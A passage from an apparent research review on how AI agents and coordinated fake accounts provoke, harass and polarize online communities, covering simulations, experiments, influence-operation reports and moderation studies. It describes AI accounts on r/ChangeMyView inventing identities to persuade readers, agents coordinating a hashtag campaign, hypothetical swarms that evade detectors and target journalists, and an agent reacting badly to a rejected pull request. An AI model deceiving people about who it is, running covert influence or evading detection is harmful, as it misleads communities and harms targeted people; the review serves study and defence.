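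In the most direct test, the researchers hid everything the targets wrote from the other agents in two discussions. The separation between camps barely changed in either. The variance in opinions stayed close to normal in one, but rose from 0.124 to 0.155 in the other, about two thirds of the average rise under a full attack. Blocking the targets' posts therefore seems to stop the camps from forming, but it may not stop opinions from spreading out.

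Targeting more agents did not reliably deepen the division. In one set of runs, as the targeted share increased from 5% to 20%, the separation index rose from 0.059 to 0.081 and then fell to 0.056. The researchers suggest that pushing too many agents into the same camp leaves the community one-sided instead of divided. The number of posts each agent read had a more consistent effect. With a tenth of the agents targeted, the variance rose from 0.071 to 0.136 when agents read twelve posts per round instead of one. An operator could therefore limit how much of a forum an agent reads before it posts, though the agent would be less well informed.

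All the agents in each simulated community used the same model and memory system. A real platform would have a mixture, so an argument that one agent stores and repeats word for word might not be preserved by another agent's memory system. The questions the agents discussed also had no factual answer. Earlier research found that language-model agents tend to converge on the accepted facts when they discuss factual questions, even if they start with conflicting beliefs.

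### TrendSim's antisocial attacker

An attack can also make people gloomier or more suspicious without changing their position on anything. *TrendSim* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) simulated such attacks on ten trending topics, each a public post that 1,000 simulated users could comment on for up to 16 hours. GLM-3-Turbo, a Chinese language model, played the users, who were based on real people's posting histories.

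The simulation had three types of attacker: trolls, spreaders of false rumors about the event, and "antisocial attackers." The antisocial attackers tried to undermine people's confidence in society, for instance by stirring up conflict between them and social institutions. After each interaction, the model updated the user's mood and trust that society is just, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of attackers | Average mood | Average trust in society | Spread of mood on positive topics |
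|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.140 |
| 10% | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.151 |
| 30% | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.190 |

Nearly all the fall in the averages came with the first 10% of attackers, and adding more seems to have made little further difference. The researchers suggest that fewer attackers can sometimes do more harm, but with only ten very different topics, the small differences between 10%, 30% and 50% could easily be noise.

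The last column is more informative about division. It gives the standard deviation of users' moods on good-news topics, which kept growing as attackers joined. Some users evidently stayed cheerful while others' moods worsened. On neutral topics, moods became slightly more alike, so the effect doesn't hold for every kind of topic. On bad news, average trust in society was 0.457 both without attackers and when half the participants were attackers, perhaps because the simulated users were already pessimistic.

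The published results combine the three types of attacker, so they can't show whether the antisocial type was worse than an ordinary troll. Filtering the comments with a language model reduced the harm in most cases, even when half the participants were attackers. However, a share that large no longer tests what a few agents can do.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

These simulations are useful as evidence about human communities only if the simulated users react roughly as people would. This limitation applies less to GraphWake, because it simulated AI agents rather than people, although their environment was much simpler than Moltbook.

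People often can't tell simulated conversations from real ones, but *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports that software could identify AI-written text with 70–80% accuracy. That held for nine models with downloadable weights, even after the researchers had tuned them to sound more human.

#### Toxicity in the wrong places

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) made an unusually careful comparison of simulated and real activity on the technology forum of Voat, a Reddit-like site whose users leaned towards the far right. The researchers ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 separate months of real activity. They used a model without the usual safety training so that the agents would not be too polite.

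The simulated forum had about the right number of users and opening posts, as expected, because its activity levels were based on other months on Voat. Its average toxicity was too high. More importantly, its opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, while its comments were less toxic. The simulated users also returned to the same people less often than real users did, possibly because they had no memory of earlier exchanges.

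These errors are a problem for research on trolling because hostility on the forum should build up in the replies, as it did on CNN.com and in the threads under journalists' tweets. A simulation that starts with a hostile post and continues with mild comments could underestimate how much an insult spreads, and a simulation without memory can't reproduce grudges between users.

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) based 100 agents on Twitter users from the 2022 Italian election, giving each agent its user's politics and usual toxicity. They then tested whether hostility within and between the four political coalitions followed the same pattern among the agents as among the real users. The correlations with the real data were not significant in 97–98% of the runs.

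The comparison within coalitions is a weak test because it uses only four pairs of numbers per run, and a correlation between four pairs has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The comparison between coalitions uses twelve pairs, so a correlation of about 0.58 would have been significant. The lack of a significant correlation there is more informative, and it is consistent with the researchers' other finding that the agents' tone varied less than people's.

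#### Opinions that drift to the middle

The same simulation had a flaw that matters more for polarization, which is that the agents' opinions generally moved towards neutral over 21 simulated days, with no one trying to calm them down. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a mathematical model that the researchers ran for comparison, showed a similar but more gradual drift. The language models tended to jump from one position to another. On civil rights, for example, supporters of one centrist coalition moved to full approval while everyone else kept their positions, whereas in the mathematical model several groups moved gradually towards the middle.

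If simulated users drift to the middle more readily than people do, a simulation will underestimate how long an attack's effects last. But other errors, such as the exaggerated toxicity that Nudo and colleagues found, would make an attack look too effective. The direction of the error seems to depend on the prompt, the model and how long the simulation runs, so no simple adjustment can correct for it.

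Agents resemble people in some respects. Hashemi and Macy found that most of the toxic content on Chirper.ai came from many moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones. Studies of human networks have found the same pattern. But a model can match that pattern and still get individual reactions wrong. It seems reasonable to trust these simulations for ideas about which attacks and remedies to study, and for warnings such as the one about opposing users making things worse. Their estimates of how much a given number of agents would divide a human community deserve very little weight.

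### Ten minutes among thirty agents

Putting real people among the agents is a better check. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) recruited 122 people to spend ten minutes on a simulated platform resembling X. Each participant was the only human among 30 agents, whose posts GPT-4o mini had written. The agents were discussing universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The researchers chose this topic because many people have no firm opinion on it.

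Some participants saw a polarized debate, in which agents made emotional, confident claims and hardly acknowledged the other side. The rest saw a moderate debate, in which agents admitted doubts and engaged with opposing views. The balance of posts in the feed also varied, with either equal numbers for and against basic income or 70% on one side. Afterwards, participants rated the debate on scales from 1 to 5.

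| How participants rated the debate | Polarized agents | Moderate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Polarized | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Emotional | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Driven by group identity | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Biased | 3.51 | 2.92 |
| Willing to express uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |

All five differences were statistically significant, and the difference in emotion was the strongest. But participants were rating the debate, not their own reactions to it. The paper's introduction refers to amplified emotional responses, whereas participants rated how emotional the discussion seemed. Since the researchers had told the polarized agents to be emotional, the result mainly confirms that participants noticed the emotion. It doesn't establish that anyone became angrier or identified more strongly with a group.

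Opinions about basic income did not change significantly on average. The largest shift, 0.41 points against it, was among the roughly 20 people who saw a polarized debate with mostly negative posts. In their longer paper on the same experiment, Donkers and Ziegler found that the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, did depend on whether the debate was polarized (p = 0.007). Both results can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

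Participants' ratings of the debate didn't explain these changes, but that doesn't justify the researchers' inference that the general atmosphere affected people without their conscious judgement. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real link between ratings and opinions, and people may have responded to something the questionnaire left out, such as a persuasive argument.

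Participants wrote an average of 0.28 comments each in the polarized debate, compared with 0.77 in the moderate one. (These figures seem to include 137 people rather than 122, since the 946 recorded interactions averaged 6.91 per person.) Research on hostile threads might suggest the opposite, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' quiz experiment had to comment, while participants here could just read. The agents also never replied to participants, because the researchers had generated all the agents' posts beforehand. The experiment therefore left out the exchanges in which people on Twitter seem to become most hostile.

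Most participants held moderate views, and the researchers suggest that extreme posts put them off. If that happens on real platforms, a few loud agents could make a community look more divided without changing anybody's mind, because moderate users would stop posting.

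## Coordinated accounts that pose as people

People on a forum judge a comment partly by how many others seem to agree with it. An operator who runs twenty agents under different names can make a hostile comment seem widely supported, whereas a single hostile agent looks like one unpleasant person.

### What extra accounts add

Suppose someone asks about bread machines on the bakers' forum, and one operator's agents write eight of the twelve replies, all of them sneering. A newcomer would probably think the regulars despise bread machines. If a single account had posted all eight, she would more likely think it belonged to a crank. The false majority might also affect what she writes. Newcomers on CNN.com were more likely to post a flagged comment when several earlier comments had been flagged, and a group of agents could post several such comments within a minute.

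Someone can also use extra accounts to stage a pile-on. For example, forty strangers might seem to dislike a baker's bread when perhaps only one person has a grudge. Software that scores each reply separately might find nothing bad enough to remove.

An operator who doesn't care who wins a quarrel can also have agents attack both sides. For example, ten agents might mock people who own bread machines while ten others mock people who knead by hand, giving real members of each group insults to answer. In 2016, people in Russia did this without AI agents when they used two Facebook pages to call opposing rallies in Houston.

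### Malicious AI swarms

According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), such a group of agents could become a malicious AI swarm. The paper defines this as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared aims while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, work with little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

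A swarm of AI agents would need five capabilities. The agents would have to coordinate without central orders, so that one operator could run thousands of personas. They would map social networks to find communities they could infiltrate. They would imitate people well enough, with local slang and irregular posting times, to evade detectors that look for copied text and synchronized accounts. They would test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Finally, they would stay active around the clock long enough to shift a community's norms and language.

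Some of this already exists. An OpenClaw agent, for example, has a persona, a memory and a schedule. Testing messages looks harder, because it requires an audience. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of small tests, but telling a 2% reply rate from a 2.5% one takes roughly 14,000 views of each version by the standard formula. A million such tests would need about 28 billion views. Bigger differences would take fewer views to detect.

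Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms will make harassment cheap. Thousands of personas could send tailored abuse to politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers or journalists, and change their approach depending on how the target responded. The abuse would look like spontaneous public anger to everyone else. The target might withdraw from public life before the platform worked out that software was responsible. Schroeder and colleagues give no example of such a campaign, and they say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate them and make money.

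Parts of this prediction are plausible. Padhi and colleagues found that models readily write generic insults when told to, and the women journalists in the Twitter study waited about a day longer to post again after heavy attacks. But neither study involved thousands of agents adapting to one real person.

During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues treat this as an example of the limits of slow, costly human labour, which AI could overcome. That seems only partly right, because the operation's audience was narrow and cheaper writing doesn't by itself bring new readers.

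### Swarms, botnets and people with chatbots

It is tempting to call any large group of fake accounts a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks in Africa, use a stricter definition. Several agents must coordinate, keep identities or roles over time, adapt to what happens and share out work among themselves. A botnet that reposts centrally written messages on a fixed schedule doesn't qualify, however many accounts it has. Neither does a team of people who use a chatbot to write for fifty accounts. The paper sets out four levels of automation:

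| Level | How the campaign works |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use models to write, translate and vary messages |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Accounts with different identities spread a common message, mostly under human direction |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Agents change their messages or targets as people respond, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and redistribute tasks |

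Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues judge that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed" and call the top level speculative. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with models drafting and translating messages and people with established accounts choosing which to post. The people contribute local knowledge, and their accounts have credibility that new ones lack. After one state-backed campaign adopted AI, it published more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

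The paper also points out that models perform worse in many African languages than in English. An agent that poses as a local may therefore give itself away. But moderation software has the same weakness, so it may miss abuse that any local reader would recognise.

### Ten agents with one hashtag

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California, used a simulated platform resembling X to test whether agents organise themselves. Ten of the 50 agents ran a political campaign. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

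The researchers told the campaign agents to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only those agents had at the start, but gave them no guidance on how to work together. In one version, the agents had only this goal. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In the most structured version, they met every five rounds to review their results, and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then picked the five most popular strategies for all of them to follow. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each.

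| | Goal only | Goal and list of teammates | Strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to one another | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what they reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary agents' reposts per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

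Giving the agents a list of their teammates' names was enough to produce much of the change. One agent wrote that it reposted a post because it "has already gained engagement from several teammates". In their meetings, the agents chose tactics used in real influence campaigns, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and repeating the same key phrases. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers got consistent results when they expanded the simulation to 500 agents.

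However, much of this coordination follows from the original instruction. Even without a list of teammates, 82% of the campaign agents' reposts were of one another's posts, compared with the 18% expected if they had picked accounts at random. At the start, nobody else was using the hashtag, so an agent told to spread it had few other posts to choose from. People had also chosen the candidate, the hashtag and the team.

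Coordination affected how the campaign agents treated one another more than it affected their audience. Ordinary agents reposted the campaign agents' posts more often but didn't comment on them more, and the audience didn't become more varied. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts when agents knew only the goal and 54% when they held meetings, but the 42% figure varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Some of the statistical tests treat pairs of agents as separate observations, although each version had only three independent runs.

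The campaign agents did not try to harass anyone, and their comments to one another became friendlier as they coordinated more. An operator planning a pile-on might need to supply only a target and a list of accounts, but this is a guess, and a model that agrees to promote a candidate might still refuse to harass a named person.

### Invented people on r/ChangeMyView

Outsiders can check the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit more thoroughly than most cases from real platforms, because Reddit later let the moderators of the forum, r/ChangeMyView, publish the AI-written comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 1,532 comments, which 33 accounts had posted between November 2024 and March 2025.

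For each reply, language models wrote 16 drafts, another model chose one, and the software posted it after a random delay. For some replies, the models also had a profile of the reader inferred from that person's past posts.

Jaidka and Ahmed report that 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have, while only 4% cited formal credentials. One commenter claimed to "work in tech" and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

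About 93% of the comments disagreed with the reader in some way and 73% conceded something, so most did both, as people do when they argue on a debating forum. The accounts fit Donath's older description of trolling as a game of identity deception, but their comments weren't trolling in the sense of posting to derail a discussion.

The case is weaker evidence about coordination. The accounts spread their 1,532 comments over 1,515 threads, so they rarely appeared together and could not have created a false majority or a pile-on. The public archive also doesn't show which model or method produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether profiling the readers made the replies more persuasive.

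The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum about it on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

### A botnet and two threat reports

In the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, published in August 2023, Yang and Menczer reported finding more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that worked together. The accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, illustrated them with stolen images, and replied to and reposted one another. They promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and spread harmful comments. Their pattern of interaction exposed them, but software for recognising AI-written text could not tell them from people. A simple script connected to ChatGPT could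 do most of this, so the case doesn't establish that a swarm was involved.

AI companies' threat reports describe operations that are more directly hostile, but outsiders can't see the chat logs and have to rely on each company to choose and interpret the cases.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its tactics included mass posting, abusive complaints about dissidents' accounts, forged documents and impersonation of US officials. OpenAI found public activity consistent with some of these claims, but people who write status reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate. An operation that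 needs hundreds of staff is also far from autonomous.

ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead without its help.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two further groups of users. One group probably worked at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. It asked for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but OpenAI reports that its models refused to write personal attacks on him. The other group generated large batches of short comments, some to harass Chinese dissidents, so the refusals evidently did not stop all the abuse. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

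OpenAI rated the June activity Category One, the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One covers activity that stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Most of the posts got little or no engagement. In an operation described in the February report, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to the popularity of the posting accounts and other factors unrelated to AI.

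### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Axios covered the announcement in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), but only about 200 of the accounts had posted about data centres. X did not name the accounts or their operator.

Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts. That may be slightly too strong, because someone can read a post without liking or answering it, and a search for one hashtag could have missed many of the 200 accounts. Still, Stan describes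 no other public check of X's claim, and this one suggests the campaign was tiny.

OpenAI's June report describes posts with the same hashtag, so the two companies were probably describing the same campaign, and their announcements shouldn't count as separate evidence that such campaigns are common. OpenAI also has a stake in the subject, since it needs data centres and related accounts targeted it with false claims.

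X's announcement that Chinese bots were stirring up opposition to data centres had 3.2 million views by the time Stan wrote about it, so far more people heard about the bots than saw them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion, and that people may mistake real users for bots. In this case, someone who complains about her electricity bill may now be mistaken for a Chinese bot.

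### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Posts that nobody reads can't persuade anyone, so these campaigns are little evidence of how covert AI messages affect people who do read them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

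Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The second result fits other evidence that AI can be very persuasive when people take part in an argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations and found that AI was reliably more persuasive. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length, which suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information faster. A fake account that leaves a one-line reply under a stranger's post has little chance to use that advantage.

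Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an open debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results from studies have not carried over to the real world. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence. The eight-week experiment is stronger evidence because it measured the effect directly.

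However, the experiment did not test the effect of a false majority, because the chatbot talked to each person in private, whereas a swarm would work by making a view seem popular among other people. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, and participants may have differed in how often they brought the policy up. Still, the result weakens the idea that a long series of subtle nudges must eventually add up to a large change.

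### Provocation without a change of opinion

An operator who wants to start a quarrel doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Provocation doesn't require reasons, and it works if the target replies angrily, insults somebody else or leaves. In Cheng and colleagues' quiz experiment, trolling comments led more people to troll, and that result doesn't depend on whether anyone changed their mind about Hillary Clinton.

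People's policy views can also change without a matching change in how they feel about opponents. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages made some people's policy views more moderate but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they treated political opponents. Switching people to X's ranked feed made their policy views more conservative without changing affective polarization. The one-point result from the chatbot experiment is therefore poor evidence that eight weeks of insults would be harmless.

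Low reach is better evidence against some kinds of trolling than others. An agent can't start a fight in a thread that nobody reads, so the accounts Linvill found probably provoked as few people as they persuaded. But harassment can work if only its target sees it. If all 59 accounts had replied to one baker, she might have received more than a hundred insults, and an analyst counting likes and reposts would still have judged the campaign a failure. Similarly, abusive complaints to a platform only have to reach its moderators.

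Accounts with few followers can also reach people by replying to posts. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes a network of accounts on X that only replied to other people's posts. The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake, yet a typical reply got several dozen views. That might be enough to humiliate someone in front of the people who read her posts, though it is too few to change an election.

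A fair test of coordinated provocation would measure how often people reply in anger, how they feel afterwards and whether they stop posting. Researchers would have to use dozens of fake accounts to insult people who hadn't agreed to it, which would be even harder to defend than the Zurich experiment.

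## Moderating hostile comments and the people who post them

Platforms have to deal with hostile comments from people, agents and coordinated groups. Moderators developed most of their methods for people, and some of these work only if the author feels embarrassed, learns the rules or worries about losing an account, which an agent won't necessarily do.

### One comment and two thresholds

Suppose an agent on the bakers' forum replies to a photograph of a loaf by writing that its baker deserves a beating. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook handles comments like this, which may break its rule against violence and incitement. A classifier scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and software compares the score with two thresholds. A comment that scores below the lower threshold stays up. If it scores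 between the two, Facebook hides it from anyone who hasn't changed their settings to show all comments. If it scores above the higher one, Facebook deletes it, leaving no sign of it for other readers, and sends the author a warning. An author who has recently broken the rules also can't post for 24 hours.

With hypothetical thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, the rolling-pin comment might score 0.93 and be removed, while the remark that sourdough is for people without friends might score 0.3 and stay. Readers can still report a low-scoring comment, and other systems can exempt a high-scoring one.

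### Why most flags can be wrong

When abuse is rare, most of the comments a classifier flags can be harmless, even if it classifies nearly all comments correctly. Suppose 1% of a forum's 100,000 comments are abusive, and its classifier catches 90% of the abusive comments but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 abusive comments and 4,950 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
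|---|---|---|
| Abusive (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless (99,000) | 4,950 | 94,050 |

Only 15% of the 5,850 flags are right, because harmless comments far outnumber abusive ones. If the forum deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would remove more than five harmless comments for each abusive one. If moderators spent 30 seconds checking each flag, they would need about 49 hours. In a thread under attack, where a tenth of the comments were abusive, two thirds of the same classifier's flags would be right.

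Real classifiers have this problem too. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for harassment in Instagram messages that teenagers had donated. Human labellers had found 40 harassing messages among 7,525. The model caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 109 other messages, so 18% of its flags were right. Its accuracy was 98.3%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 99.5%. The researchers also adjusted the model's prompt using the same labelled messages, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

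A high threshold can make a classifier's flags much more reliable. Before running an experiment on Twitter, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (*Reconsidering Tweets*, 2021) had people check a sample of replies that Twitter's classifier had flagged. For 95% of those replies, a majority of reviewers judged the reply toxic. The study doesn't report how many toxic replies the classifier missed, a number that a high threshold usually increases.

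### Replacing Perspective API

Many sites need a new classifier because Perspective API closes at the end of December 2026. Coral, a commenting system used by more than 100 newsrooms, relied on it. Jigsaw, which runs the API, stopped taking requests for access in February and will not help existing users move to another tool. Jigsaw says better AI has reduced demand for a single-purpose classifier. On the support forum of Discourse, a popular program for running forums, people who asked about a replacement were advised to use a general language model.

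A forum that switches classifiers can't keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one may correspond to 0.4 or 0.9 from another. Language models also make different mistakes, such as flagging too many comments that contain "you", as Yue and Vance found. A moderator would need to test the new tool on the forum's own comments before letting it delete anything.

### Rage bait

Even an accurate toxicity classifier misses much provocation, because people can provoke others without being rude. *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies rage bait in Japanese posts on X. In one example, the writer says that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing, and wonders why. The post has no insults or swearing for a toxicity filter to catch, but it is well designed to start an argument.

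The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini label posts by whether the author seemed to want to provoke readers and whether readers were likely to get angry. They trained several smaller models on these labels and combined the best three by vote. The resulting detector matched GPT's labels on 84% of posts in a test set that was half rage bait. However, people often disagree about how to label such posts. Two people who labelled 200 posts agreed with each other only 78.5% of the time and with GPT about 75% of the time.

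The researchers then ran the detector on 17.4 million posts from 2022 and 2023, and it flagged 6.4% of them. Many of those flags were probably wrong. GPT had labelled only 4.1% of an earlier random sample as rage bait. If 4.1% of these posts were also rage bait and the detector caught 86% of them, as it did in the test, about 45% of the flagged posts would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because the two samples had different rules for which posts to include.

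Flagged posts gained replies and quotes faster than other posts, relative to the author's number of followers, while likes grew at about the same rate. Anger appeared in 26.6% of replies to flagged posts and 4.3% of replies to others. These results fit the idea that engagement ranking promotes provocative posts, since X gives replies much more weight than likes. But the flagged posts were also far more often about politics, vaccines and discrimination, which start arguments even when people write about them politely. The detector may also have learned, in part, to recognise posts that attract a response, which would add to the difference. About nine tenths of the rage-bait examples in its training data came from a batch that the researchers had chosen partly for high engagement, compared with about half of the other examples.

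An agent could easily write posts like the one about political labels, and its operator wouldn't need to get past any safety training. The detector is too uncertain for a platform to delete such posts automatically, because that would also remove many sincere political opinions. A platform could more reasonably use it to decide which threads a moderator should read first.

### Deletion with a warning and silent hiding

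Facebook's thresholds give researchers something close to an experiment. Two comments that score just above and just below the deletion threshold are nearly identical, but Facebook usually deletes one and only hides the other. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, used this to measure the effect of deletion in 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. They measured rule-breaking by counting how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

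| Outcome | Typical number just below the threshold | Change after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking comments later in a short thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| All comments later in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Rule-breaking comments by a first-time offender over the next week | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| All comments by a first-time offender over the next week | 13 | −4.6 |

Short threads (those with no more than 20 comments before the one Facebook acted on) became roughly half as long after a deletion, so some of the fall in rule-breaking happened because people wrote less. But rule-breaking fell by more than commenting did. In longer threads, deletion had no significant effect.

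Four weeks later, first-time offenders were still breaking the rules less often, but the fall in their total commenting was no longer significant. Repeat offenders improved by a similar amount over the same period.

The effect on short threads remained when the researchers left out the original author's comments. Other people never saw the warning, so they couldn't have been reacting to it. The effect most likely remained because they had one less threat to answer, so this is some of the better evidence for contagion on a real platform.

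Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or anyone else, as in the Nextdoor trials. The warning may not be what made deletion effective, because deletion also differs from hiding in removing the comment completely and applying to comments with higher scores. The study covers only suspected threats and incitement, so the results might differ for ordinary insults.

If an agent posts the threat, deletion should still help the thread, because people react to a threat whoever wrote it and other agents can't fetch a deleted comment. The effect on the agent that posted it is much less certain. An agent whose tools fetch only new threads would never receive the warning. One that did receive it might respond badly, as Rathbun did to a rejected pull request. A 24-hour suspension would at least stop the account from posting, however the agent interpreted it.

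### Asking people to reconsider

Platforms can also intervene before a comment appears. In early 2021, Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter at the time, randomly divided 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply into two groups. For six weeks, when people in one group tried to send such a reply, Twitter showed them a message asking whether they wanted to review it. They could edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

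People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, the researchers judged 37 less offensive than the original, 60 about as offensive and 3 more offensive. Eighteen only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. People who saw the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other group, but did not reply less often in total. Of the replies they received, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for the other group.

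People who regularly wrote offensive replies responded to their first prompt about as well as people who wrote only one. But people cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later prompt.

The timing of a prompt may matter more than its wording. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 people using an imitation news feed. The messages, which appeared when participants entered the site, appealed to things like empathy, reputation and what other people do. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. But the experiment measured reactions to other people's posts rather than what participants wrote, so it doesn't directly contradict the Twitter result.

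Twitter's prompt was a screen with buttons, which an agent posting through a software tool wouldn't see. A platform could send the question back through the tool and hold the post until the agent answered. This would resemble the reminder that Hashemi and Macy tested on Chirper.ai's agents. But the researchers designed the Twitter prompt for people in a "hot state", who may feel differently after a pause. After the same pause, an agent would still have the same persona file and hostile thread in its context.

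### Posting the rules

In an experiment covering 2,190 discussions on Reddit's science forum, r/science, J. Nathan Matias tested whether a reminder of the rules improves newcomers' comments. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* describes the message, which appeared at the top of some discussions in August and September 2016. The message said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic, and that the forum had 1,200 moderators.

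Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised this by 8.4 percentage points. Most of the rules had nothing to do with hostility, so the message may mainly have reduced jokes and off-topic remarks.

The message also attracted newcomers. Threads with it were 70% more likely to have new users comment, according to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*. If that means 70% more comments by newcomers, moderators would have had more to remove even though newcomers were better behaved. Without the message, about 48 of every 100 comments by newcomers would break the rules. With it, there would be 170 comments, of which about 66 would break the rules. A forum that wants new members might accept the extra work, but it might be too much for one with few moderators.

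Posted rules could reach an agent more easily than a warning or a prompt, because they are part of the thread it reads. The agent might not follow them, though, since agents on Moltbook took little notice of soft advice. A careful operator may also have told the agent to treat text from strangers as information rather than instructions, to protect it from manipulation. The mention of 1,200 moderators is an implied threat that probably works best on people who would mind having a comment removed.

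### Chatbots that talk to toxic users

A more ambitious idea is to talk with people about their behaviour. Human moderators rarely have the time or patience for this, but a chatbot isn't limited by either. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested such a chatbot in seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people who had posted comments that Perspective API rated as toxic and that moderators or automatic rules had removed. About 12% agreed to take part, without payment. The researchers put some of the 893 participants in a control group that never talked to the chatbot, and recorded 553 conversations between the chatbot and the rest.

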